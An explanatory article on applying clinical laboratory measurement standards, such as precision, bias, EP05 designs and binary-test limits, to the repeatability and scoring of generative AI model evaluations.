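# Using clinical laboratory reliability standards to evaluate generative AI models

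## What a laboratory must show about a test, and how generative models are tested

Clinical laboratory reliability standards are the rules and statistical methods that medical laboratories use to show how far a doctor can trust a test result. They cover how much repeated results vary, how results shift between days, instruments or sites, and whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Generative AI models, which produce text, code or images on request, raise a similar concern because one model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers who test these models have begun to use laboratories' terms and some of their methods.

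### One glucose sample

A doctor suspects that a patient has diabetes, so a nurse draws a tube of blood, the specimen, after the patient has fasted overnight. The doctor wants to know the concentration of glucose in the patient's plasma at the moment of the draw, in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). This concentration is the measurand, which JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The Vocabulary is the standard dictionary of metrology, the science of measurement. Eight international organisations support it, including the international federation of clinical chemists.

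The word "intended" matters in that definition because the quantity an instrument measures can differ from the one the laboratory wants to know. Blood cells keep using up glucose inside the tube, so an analyser can accurately measure the concentration in the tube at noon and still not give the concentration at the time of the draw. The Vocabulary gives the example of a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is the measurand. If the rod is in a room at 23 °C, the measured length needs a correction. JCGM also warns against calling a substance such as glucose the measurand, because a substance is not a quantity.

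A measurement procedure is the written description of how to get a result from a sample, usually in enough detail for an operator to follow. In a typical glucose procedure, a technician spins a tube of blood to separate the plasma. An analyser then mixes a little plasma with enzymes that react with glucose and records how much light the mixture absorbs.

The analyser registers light, and calibration establishes how much light corresponds to how much glucose. The laboratory runs calibrators, which are materials with known glucose concentrations, and uses the readings to convert a patient's reading into mmol/L. Control material also has a known or expected value, but the laboratory uses it to check the calibration. It runs the control in the same way as a patient's specimen and compares the result with the expected value. eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, the part of the US federal regulations on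 laboratory testing, lets a laboratory use calibration material as a control only if it comes from a different lot than the one that calibrated the test. Otherwise an error in that lot would affect both the calibration and the check, and would go unnoticed.

### Scatter and bias

If a laboratory measures the same plasma ten times, the results will differ a little. The Vocabulary defines precision as the closeness of agreement between such repeated measurements "under specified conditions", and the kind of precision depends on those conditions. Repeatability is precision over a short time with the same procedure, operators, instrument, operating conditions and location. Within-laboratory precision, which the Vocabulary calls intermediate precision, is precision over a longer period with the same procedure and location, though operators, calibrators and even instruments may change. Reproducibility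 is precision across different locations, operators and instruments. The Vocabulary recommends that a laboratory state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, a framework for comparing repeated evaluations of language systems, infers from these definitions that repeatability and reproducibility are properties of a set of measurements, not of an object, a score or a conclusion. AI researchers commonly miss this. In Belz's notation, measuring a measurand m on an object O at time t under conditions C returns a value v. Repeatability is the precision of the values v₁, v₂, … vₙ when C is the same for all of them. Reproducibility is the general case, in which C may differ. A claim that a model is "reproducible" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies C.

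Chesher (2008), in *Evaluating Assay Precision*, works through a small example with calcium. It uses measurements of one sample, three times a day for five days. On the first day the results were 2.015, 2.013 and 1.963 mmol/L. The scatter within days gives a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a result from the average, of 0.023 mmol/L, and this is the repeatability. But the daily averages moved too, from 2.000 on the second day to 1.965 on the fourth and fifth. The squares of standard deviations, called variances, add up when the sources of scatter are independent:

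within-laboratory variance = variance within runs + variance between runs

Including the variation between days raises the standard deviation to about 0.026 mmol/L. The difference is modest here, but repeating the test on a single day could not have revealed it. Chesher adds that even the repeatability tends to be too small if a laboratory estimates it from one run, because conditions that day may not be typical.

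Laboratories often divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV), which for the calcium sample is about 1.3%. What counts as a good CV depends heavily on the test. Belz cites figures from below 10% for enzyme assays to above 300% for assays of the amount of virus in a sample.

A low CV is not evidence that the results are right. The laboratory must also measure bias, the systematic difference between the average result and an accepted reference value, which requires a sample whose value it already knows from a better source. The table shows invented readings from four glucose procedures, each applied five times to plasma with a reference value of 5.00 mmol/L.

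| Procedure | Readings (mmol/L) | Mean | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and right | 4.98, 5.01, 5.00, 5.03, 4.98 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Precise and wrong | 5.58, 5.61, 5.60, 5.63, 5.58 | 5.60 | +0.60 | 0.02 |
| Right on average, scattered | 4.40, 5.50, 4.90, 5.70, 4.50 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Wrong and scattered | 5.00, 6.10, 5.50, 6.30, 5.10 | 5.60 | +0.60 | 0.58 |

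The precise and wrong procedure is probably the most dangerous of these, because a repeat test would seem to confirm its error. The American Diabetes Association puts the start of prediabetes at a fasting value of 5.6 mmol/L, so a healthy patient at 5.0 would land on or near the threshold every time. If a procedure has scatter but no bias, averaging repeated readings reduces the error. The average of five readings with a standard deviation of 0.58 has a standard error of 0.26, and more readings shrink it further. Patients normally get only one reading, though, and one reading from this procedure could be 4.4 or 5.7. The *User Verification of Precision Implementation Guide* from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes the protocols that many laboratories follow, accordingly treats a procedure as accurate only if it is both precise and low in bias.

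### The other meaning of "reliability"

Psychologists and educational testers also repeat their tests, but they usually want to know something else. They give the same test twice to the same people and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores, which they call test-retest reliability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on the evaluation of AI systems, belongs to this tradition, with models in the place of students. It defines reliability as a share of variance:

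reliability = variance from real differences between subjects ÷ total variance

The result has no unit, and it depends on who takes the test. Suppose a glucose analyser has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 mmol/L. In a diabetes clinic, where patients' true values might have a standard deviation of 2.0 mmol/L, the reliability is 4.00 ÷ (4.00 + 0.04), or 0.99. Among healthy people with a standard deviation of 0.3 mmol/L, it is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.04), or 0.69. The reliability is lower in the second group because the true values vary less, even though the analyser's error is the same. A correlation also fails to detect a constant shift. If every patient's second reading were exactly 1 mmol/L higher than the first, the test-retest correlation would still be perfect.

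Both traditions start from repeated tests, which makes them easy to confuse. A doctor can use a standard deviation in mmol/L to judge how far off one patient's result may be, while a researcher uses a reliability coefficient to judge how well the test separates the members of a particular group. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, an AI test can therefore have high overall reliability across a mixed group of models and still fail to separate the strongest ones, because they get nearly every question right.

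### The order of the checks

A glucose test passes through several hands before and after it goes into service, and the checks come in a definite order.

1. The developer establishes performance. The developer may be a manufacturer or a laboratory that builds its own test. Under the US rules a laboratory that does this must determine, as applicable, the test's accuracy, precision, sensitivity to small amounts, susceptibility to interfering substances, reportable range and normal values. For precision CLSI offers developers a protocol named EP05.
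2. The laboratory that buys a finished test verifies it. It shows that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range, and that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. CLSI's protocol for checking the precision claim, EP15, is much shorter than EP05.
3. Controls monitor the test in use. eCFR sets a general minimum, for tests that yield a number, of two control materials of different concentrations on each day that the laboratory tests patients. The laboratory may not report patient results until the controls pass. It must run them again after a complete change of reagents or the replacement of a critical part.
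4. Outside samples compare laboratories. This is proficiency testing, in which an external programme sends samples to many laboratories. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Routine chemistry* (2016) requires such a programme to provide at least five samples per event and three events a year. A result passes if it falls within set limits around a target value. The US Department of Health & Human Services (2022) expresses these limits as percentages and for some substances adds a fixed limit, because a percentage alone can be needlessly strict at low concentrations.

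The later steps depend on the earlier ones. A laboratory needs a stated claim before it can verify a test against it, and it needs to know how much control results normally vary before it can tell whether today's result is abnormal.

Most of this work is analytical validation, which shows that a test measures the intended quantity accurately and precisely. Laboratories do this mainly by testing samples, many with known values, and do not need to track what happens to patients.

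Clinical validation is the evidence that a test result is informative about patients in the intended use, for instance that a fasting glucose above some threshold identifies people with diabetes. It is needed because a test can pass every analytical check while measuring a substance that is irrelevant to that use. The usual measures include diagnostic sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, and diagnostic specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative.

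*Regulation of laboratory-developed tests and in-house in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (Kahles, Volckmar and colleagues, 2025) found that US federal inspection of tests that laboratories develop themselves does not include a review of clinical validation, although New York and some accrediting bodies require that review. The European Union's regulation covers both analytical and clinical performance.

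### How a generative model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token on a fixed list, based on the user's request (the prompt) and what it has already written. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

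A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of the token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a user asks whether a fasting glucose of 5.8 mmol/L is normal, and only three tokens could plausibly begin the answer: "No" with a score of 2, "It" with a score of 1 and "Yes" with a score of 0. The answer begins with "Yes" 9% of the time at a temperature of 1, less than 2% of the time at 0.5 and 19% of the time at 2. At a temperature of 0, the software by convention skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. One unlikely draw can greatly affect the rest of the answer because every later token depends on the earlier ones. An answer that begins with "Yes" will tend to go on to explain why the value is normal.

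Part of the variation in a model's answers therefore comes from its temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chose. A glucose analyser has no setting that makes its results more random. Lowering the temperature does not remove every source of variation, however. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a model at temperature 0 still gives different responses when the wording or layout of the prompt changes.

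### From answers to scores

Researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right, so a model that solves 164 of 200 coding problems scores 82%. Those 200 problems are a sample of all the coding problems someone might have written, and Stanford AIMS Lab notes that another sample would rank the models somewhat differently.

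Scoring is easy when the answer is a letter, a number or a program that either passes its tests or fails them, but harder when the answer is free text. Somebody has to read and grade a summary of a patient's history or advice on a high glucose result, often using a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. Human graders are slow and expensive and they disagree with one another, so evaluators often use a judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. Like the model being tested, a judge produces its output token by token, which can add scatter to the scores. A judge can also be biased. Some favour an answer because of its position, such as the first of two. An analysis of reliability does not detect this bias, just as repeating a test does not reveal the constant error of the precise but wrong glucose procedure.

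Text poses a further difficulty because measurement, as JCGM defines it, does not apply to nominal properties, which have no magnitude. One of the Vocabulary's examples is the sequence of amino acids in a protein chain. A model's answer is also a sequence, made of tokens, and ten answers to one question have no mean or standard deviation until someone converts each answer to a number. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties, with terms that come mainly from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) also record a November 2025 workshop on AI, at which metrologists saw a need for terms that people in both fields would recognise.

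Repetition looks like an easy laboratory check to apply to a generative model, since anyone can ask the same question again. Bias is harder to estimate because the estimate needs a reference value, and it is unclear what the reference value of a good summary would be. It is also hard to match the parts of a laboratory test to those of a model evaluation. In the glucose test, the analyser measures the plasma, whereas a language model might be the thing under test, the judge that grades it, or a diagnostic tool whose answers about patients are themselves the results.

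## Deciding which part of an AI evaluation is the measuring instrument

Before repeating an evaluation, an evaluator must decide which part of it is the instrument and which is the specimen, because this determines which variation counts as error. If a language model answers a question differently on a second run, the difference might be a measurement error or a real feature of the model that the evaluator wants to know about.

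Evaluators can assign the roles in three ways.

| Assignment | Instrument | Specimen | What the user wants to know | Variation in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model as instrument | The model, with its prompt and settings | A case, such as a patient's record | Whether the patient has diabetes | Measurement error |
| 2. Model as specimen | The benchmark, with its items, scoring software and any judge | The model at stated settings | How often the model solves such problems | A property of the model |
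| 3. Judge as instrument | The judge, with its rubric | One fixed output | How good the output is | None, because the output stays the same |

A hospital that uses a model to read patients' records treats the model as an instrument, like any other medical device. The model is also the instrument in semantic repeatability scores, which compare its repeated answers by their meaning.

Most benchmarks treat the model as the specimen. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such evaluations as "a common measurement instrument". If a benchmark uses a judge, the judge is one component of that instrument, just as a light detector is one component of a glucose analyser. An evaluator can also test the judge by itself, in which case the specimen is the output that the judge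 scores.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), similarly distinguishes generating outputs from grading them. It recommends that evaluators always grade different models in the same way. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt and settings depends on their goal, since a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what it can do.

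### Two kinds of variation in a blood test

Laboratories already separate variation in the specimen from variation in the instrument. *Variation in Laboratory Reports* defines within-subject biological variation as the random fluctuation of a substance around a person's own set point. Analytical variation comes from the test method and equipment, and occurs even when one instrument measures the same sample twice in quick succession. When a doctor compares two results from one patient, the difference reflects both kinds of variation.

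A patient's fasting glucose varies more than the assay does. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* uses a CV of 2.5% for the assay and 5.7% for the patient. *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation studies* puts the patient's CV at 5.0%, with an interval from 4.1% to 12.0%. Using the first paper's figures, the combined CV is √(2.5² + 5.7²), or 6.2%, and a perfect analyser would reduce it only to 5.7%. If a patient's set point is 5.5 mmol/L, their glucose will be above the prediabetes threshold of 5.6 on some mornings, and a high reading on those mornings is correct.

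Laboratories separate the two kinds by measuring each sample twice. In *Evaluation of method performance for oxidative stress biomarkers in urine*, researchers collected seven urine samples from each participant over 30 days and measured them in duplicate. Two measurements of one sample can differ only because of the assay, so the researchers calculated

analytical variance = Σd² ÷ 2n

where d is the difference between the two measurements in a pair and n is the number of pairs. They subtracted this from the total variance within each person, and the remainder was biological.

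The same method works for a model whose answers a judge grades. A new answer to the same item corresponds to a new sample, and a second grading of the same answer to a duplicate measurement. Suppose a model answers an item five times and the judge grades each answer twice out of 10, giving 6 and 7, 8 and 8, 4 and 5, 7 and 6, and 9 and 9. The squared differences add up to 3, so the judge's variance is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. The first grades alone have a variance of 3.7, which leaves 3.4 from differences between the model's answers, so a more consistent judge would hardly reduce the scatter in this example.

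The comparison with biology is imperfect because a patient has no equivalent of a temperature setting. The model may also change between measurements. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) points out that classical reliability assumes an unchanging system, while AI systems can shift in ways an observer cannot see directly. An evaluator who treats the model as the specimen should therefore test a named model snapshot, because a provider's update could otherwise look like ordinary variation.

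### Seven correct answers in ten runs

Suppose a test question asks whether a patient's fasting glucose of 5.8 mmol/L is in the normal range. The right answer is no. A model answers the question ten times, at the same sampling temperature its users get, and is right seven times.

If the model is the instrument, the case is the specimen, and three of the model's ten readings of it were wrong. The case was identical in every run, so all of the disagreement between readings is analytical error. Users normally get one answer, so the developer should report the chance that a single answer is wrong and the chance that two runs disagree. Here those are about 30% and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The developer could also build a product that runs the model five times and gives the majority answer. If the runs are independent, this raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 84%. The measurement procedure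 would then include the five runs and the vote, and the developer would have to test it as a whole.

If the model is the specimen, 70% is the result. The measurand is the model's success rate on this item, and the three wrong answers are evidence about that rate. The evaluator should report the rate with the number of runs, the model snapshot, the prompt and the temperature. The evaluator should also report the uncertainty, which is large with only ten runs: a standard 95% interval is about 40% to 89%. More runs would narrow the interval but would not make the model more consistent.

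If the judge is the instrument, the ten answers are ten specimens, and the count of seven does not measure the judge's precision. To measure it, the evaluator has to run the judge on each answer again and report how often the verdict changes. Checking whether the verdicts are right also requires comparing them with human grades. If the judge had instead graded one fixed answer ten times and passed it seven times, the variation in its verdicts would be entirely analytical error. A report that gives only "70% over ten runs" does not show which experiment was run.

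The score also depends on the rule for combining runs. The item scores 0.7 if the ten runs are averaged. It scores 1 under a majority vote or under pass@10, which counts an item as solved if at least one of ten attempts is correct. It scores 0 if all ten answers must be correct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to choose a rule that fits what they intend to measure and to document the rule.

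### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

An evaluator who mistakes the model's own variation for error in the benchmark will want to remove it, most obviously by setting the temperature to zero. This is a mistake if users run the model at another temperature, just as it would be a mistake to give a patient a drug that steadies their glucose right before a blood draw.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows what happens to the statistics. Miller divides the variance of a benchmark score over n items into two parts:

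variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within items) ÷ n

If a model's chances of success on a benchmark of true-or-false items are spread evenly from 0 to 100% at a temperature of 1, the variance between items is 1/12, and the variance within items, for one run each, is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets right an item it previously got right 70% of the time and always gets wrong one it previously got right 30% of the time. The variance within items disappears, but the variance between items triples to 1/4.

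The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so setting the temperature to 0 does not make the estimate more precise. It also prevents the evaluator from improving the estimate with repeated runs, which reduce only the variance within items. With ten runs per item at a temperature of 1, the total falls to 1/12 + 1/60, or 1/10. On a benchmark of 200 items, the standard error is then 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 at a temperature of 0.

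Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's other example, the chances of success range from one third to 100%, and lowering the temperature to 0 raises the average from 67% to 75%. The benchmark score would then overstate how well the model performs for people who use it at a temperature of 1.

Temperature affects success rates differently across real test items. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically with 1,500 answers per item at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The success rate on some items was highest near zero and fell as the temperature rose, while on others the model failed at zero, did best at a higher temperature and then got worse. The lowest temperature they sampled was 0.075, so for the rates at exactly zero they assumed that a model with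 no outside source of randomness always gives the same answer. Because the pattern depends on the item, an evaluator cannot use one fixed correction to convert a score at zero into the score that users would see.

Setting the temperature to zero may not even make the results steady. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) still found substantial variability at temperatures of 0.0 and 0.3 when language models assessed the quality of written requirements.

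Testing at temperature zero makes sense if the product itself runs at zero. The developer of a diagnostic model may choose that setting as part of the instrument's design, and an evaluator may choose it for a judge. But it may turn some of the scatter into bias. A judge that would otherwise pass a borderline answer in six gradings out of ten might pass it every time at zero.

### The precision and resolution of a benchmark

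When the model is the specimen, the benchmark is the measuring instrument and should come with an instrument's specifications. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) asked researchers to state a benchmark's precision and its resolution, which is the smallest difference it can detect. They complained that researchers often compared two AI systems without checking whether the benchmark could detect the difference between them.

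Their example was WS353, a benchmark for software that estimates how similar two words are. Its creators had 13 to 16 people rate each of 353 word pairs from 0 to 10 and averaged the ratings. Researchers usually score a system by rank correlation, which is 1 if the system puts the word pairs in the same order as the human averages.

WS353 was an imprecise instrument. Ratings of the same word pair had an average standard deviation of 1.7 points. For "precedent" and "antecedent", some raters gave 0 and others 9.5. Welty and colleagues call agreement between raters repeatability, although JCGM's definition requires the same operators.

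To find the resolution, researchers asked people which of two word pairs was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. The answers reached 95% agreement with WS353 only when the pairs' WS353 scores were at least 1.8 points apart. Almost half of the possible comparisons in WS353 involve a smaller gap, so much of the ranking that systems have to match is uncertain.

Welty and colleagues then looked at four systems with published correlations from 0.739 to 0.841. They recalculated each system's correlation with every rater separately, found no significant difference between any two systems, and concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four. That conclusion is probably too strong. The average of 13 raters' scores is less noisy than one rater's scores, and their test appears to treat each system's raters as a separate group, although the same people's ratings were used for all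 four. The systems also kept the same order when Welty and colleagues collected two new sets of ratings.

The scores, however, changed a great deal. The best system fell from 0.841 on the original ratings to 0.748 and 0.670 on the new ones, and 0.670 is lower than the worst system's original score. A researcher who compared scores from different versions of the benchmark could easily have concluded that a worse system was better.

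### Stating what an evaluation measured

In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called for a separate discipline of "model metrology". Early microscopists built their own instruments, and specialists later took over the work. Saxon and colleagues wanted the same to happen with benchmarks, which language model researchers mostly build themselves.

They objected above all to vague measurands such as "reasoning", and proposed tests of specific jobs whose limits an expert can describe. Their example was an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer. General benchmarks were unlikely to predict this failure, but the airline could have tested the chatbot against its own policies. They also wanted benchmarks to generate new items, so that models could not memorise the test. In laboratory terms, however, new items change the instrument,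 so evaluators would need to show that successive sets are equally hard, much as a laboratory reruns its controls after a complete change of reagents.

Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the blog of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". For example, an evaluator may claim to have measured mathematical reasoning after measuring only accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. The post treats the choice of measurement targets as an open research question and does not set a standard.

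NIST's *New Report*, the center's February 2026 announcement of a statistical guide, separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of items. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions, so its uncertainty must include the chance that another sample of items would have been easier or harder. In Miller's first example, with 200 items and ten runs each, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for generalized accuracy but only 0.9 for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on one measure but not the other.

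Even when accuracy is clearly defined, models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter when the model is the instrument. Suppose two models both score 70%, but one has a 70% chance of success on every item, while the other is always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the rest. As a diagnostic tool, the first could give the same patient different answers on different days, while the second would repeat its mistakes. NIST found a milder version of this contrast between two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on individual questions about simple tables of data than on those about whether an argument was logically valid.

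## Measuring repeatability with the same model, items and settings

To measure repeatability, an AI evaluator can rerun an item with a fixed model snapshot, prompt and temperature, but has to decide how many times and how to spread the runs over time.

Developers of laboratory tests make these choices with EP05, CLSI's *Evaluation of Precision of Quantitative Measurement Procedures*, whose fourth edition appeared in 2025. In the classic EP05 design, a laboratory measures one sample on 20 days, with two runs a day and two measurements, called replicates, in each run, for a total of 80 results. According to Chesher, the laboratory should do this at two or more concentrations. In the third edition (2014), CLSI expected the 20 × 2 × 2 design to keep serving "the great majority of quantitative assays" and added advice on adapting it to a test's main sources of scatter.

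### Eighty glucose results

Suppose a laboratory applies this design to a glucose control and gets 80 results that average 244.2 mg/dL (about 13.6 mmol/L). It then uses a nested analysis of variance to divide the scatter among replicates, runs and days. "Nested" means that each replicate belongs to one run and each run to one day.

The analysis produces a mean square for each level, the sum of squared deviations at that level divided by the number of independent comparisons. The mean square for runs includes some replicate scatter, because a run's average depends on its two replicates. The mean square for days includes both replicate and run scatter. The laboratory therefore starts with the replicates and works upwards, subtracting the scatter that comes from the levels below.

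| Source | Independent comparisons | Mean square | Variance component | Standard deviation (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates within a run | 40 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Runs within a day | 20 | 14.1 | (14.1 − 7.9) ÷ 2 = 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Days | 19 | 21.9 | (21.9 − 14.1) ÷ 4 = 1.95 | 1.4 |

The divisors are 2 and 4 because a shift in one run moves two results and a shift in one day moves four. The repeatability standard deviation is √7.9, or 2.8 mg/dL. The within-laboratory standard deviation includes all three components:

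√(7.9 + 3.1 + 1.95) = √12.95 = 3.6 mg/dL

As CVs, these are 1.2% and 1.5%.

Averaging two replicates from the same run would halve only the within-run component, lowering the laboratory's standard deviation from 3.6 to 3.0. No number of replicates in one run could lower it below 2.2, because the run and day components would remain. Averaging repeated runs of a benchmark has a similar limit.

Standard deviations are hard to estimate precisely, even from 80 results. The 40 independent comparisons here give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 3.6 mg/dL for the repeatability. AI evaluators often run a benchmark only three to five times. With five normally distributed total scores, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Evaluators can get a much more precise estimate from the results on individual items, because each item adds its own comparisons.

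### The same design for a model

A laboratory replicate is close to what AI researchers call a run. In the table, a "session" is a group of runs that an evaluator starts together.

| In the laboratory | In a model evaluation | Variation it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Another run of the same item in the same session | Random choice of tokens |
| Run | A new session at another time of day | Demand on the provider's servers |
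| Day | Another day | Changes in the provider's hardware or software, or in websites that the model consults |
| Same instrument and reagent lot | Same model snapshot, prompt, temperature and scoring software | None, because these stay fixed |

Each repeat must start a fresh conversation, or the model could read its earlier answer. A full 20 × 2 × 2 study would mean running the whole benchmark 80 times, which is expensive for long tasks. An evaluator could begin with fewer days and add more if the results differ from day to day. Running everything in one afternoon would be cheaper still, but could not show this variation.

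Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, used a design much like this one. They asked three older OpenAI models for reference intervals, the ranges of results that laboratories treat as normal, for a hypothetical 30-year-old man or woman. They ran two sessions a day for five days. In each session, they sent each model 100 identical requests for every combination of laboratory test and sex, for a total of 726,000 requests across the study.

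The answers were numbers, so Meyer and colleagues could calculate CVs directly. The median CV was 26.5% for the lower limit of the interval and 15.8% for the upper limit. The newer models varied less. At the upper limit, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median CV was nearly four times that of GPT-4o.

These figures probably understate the variation, because Meyer and colleagues excluded 75 laboratory tests, with 410,645 requests, for which fewer than 80% of the answers used the same unit. They analysed only 246,842 of the answers. But some of the variation may come from the question. CVs for the lower limit were about three times as high for tests that lack international standardisation as for well-standardised ones. Without that standardisation, laboratories that use different methods can have different reference intervals, so a request that does not name the method may have several correct answers. The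 published CVs pool the sessions, so they do not show whether the models varied more within a session or between days.

### Why identical requests get different answers

At the temperatures people normally use, most of the scatter probably comes from the random draw of tokens. Software draws them with a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Answers often still differ when the seed is fixed or the temperature is set to zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling, and that the calculation that produces the token scores can vary too.

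In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The wording varied more than the answers. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 81% of European history questions, but wrote exactly the same text on only 9%.

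Atil and colleagues suspected that the methods providers use to serve many users quickly caused results to vary between runs. When they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own computers without these methods, the results were identical every time.

Horace He and colleagues described the main cause in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. It begins with rounding, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

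A model's server processes requests from several users in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends partly on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how many other people are using the server. This usually doesn't affect the answer. But if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Willison (2025) quotes one company's conclusion that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, but only one answer when the software's arithmetic did not depend on the batch.

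The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for any given batch, so a developer who tests a model alone on a quiet server may see no variation while customers on a busy server do. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes temperature-zero answers that change with the batch.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes. The variation due to rounding was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

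Answers can also vary because servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse could change the answer even when every request was sent alone, so that other users' requests could not affect the batch. An evaluator who sends an item twice in a row may be comparing a fresh calculation with a partly stored one. Shuffling the items would make this less systematic.

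Engineers can remove these differences, but doing so slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced between 1 and 18 different outputs. The deterministic mode always produced one, but was about 34% slower on average. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this may be why developers largely confine the method to debugging and verification.

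To measure repeatability, an evaluator should let the seed and the server load vary as they do for users. On a deterministic server with a fixed seed, 80 runs would all give the same answer, so the standard deviation would be zero, even though a user with another seed might get a different answer. A deterministic server is still useful for finding bugs.

### When the result is only pass or fail

CLSI assumes in EP05 that the measurement process is stable and that the scatter from each source is independent and normally distributed. These assumptions are often reasonable for glucose, but a single benchmark item usually gives only a pass or a fail, which is not normally distributed. Even total scores may not be normal. Atil and colleagues ran two models 20 times on college mathematics and found that the mean and median scores were far from the most common score.

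Pass/fail results also lack a separate standard deviation. For an item that a model passes with probability p, the variance between runs is

p × (1 − p)

so the pass rate alone determines the scatter. It is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The CV is especially misleading here. An item with a 90% pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a CV of 33%. If the evaluator counted failures instead of passes, the standard deviation would still be 0.3, but the CV would be 300%.

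For tests with two possible results, CLSI refers developers to another standard, EP12, *Evaluation of Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Performance* (2023). Such tests range from home COVID-19 kits to gene sequencing that diagnoses a particular cancer, according to CLSI's announcement. Under EP12, the developer estimates two concentrations, C5 and C95, at which 5% and 95% of repeated tests are positive. A sample with a concentration between the two can easily get a different result when it is retested. A narrower interval means a more precise test.

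Suppose a glucose analyser has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2 mmol/L, but its display shows only whether the reading is above 5.6. A normal error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in each direction 5% of the time. C5, the concentration that gives a positive result 5% of the time, is therefore 5.6 − 1.645 × 0.2, or about 5.3 mmol/L, and C95, which gives one 95% of the time, is about 5.9. Repeated tests will always be negative for a patient at 4.5 but will be positive half the time for a patient at 5.6.

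The counterpart in a benchmark is the group of items that a model passes only sometimes, for instance between 5% and 95% of the time. A laboratory can prepare samples of known concentration on either side of the threshold, but nobody knows in advance how hard an item will be for a particular model. An evaluator therefore has to find these items by running each one repeatedly and counting the passes.

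A few runs are enough to identify most of the very uncertain items. An item with a 50% pass rate has only a 1 in 16 chance of giving the same result five times. But an item with a 95% pass rate will pass all five runs 77% of the time. An evaluator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

The count is useful because a developer can respond differently to consistent and occasional failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times. Princeton's own research on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, uses five runs. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developer can identify those tasks and either work on them or keep them away from the agent. This is not possible if the agent fails on different tasks each time.

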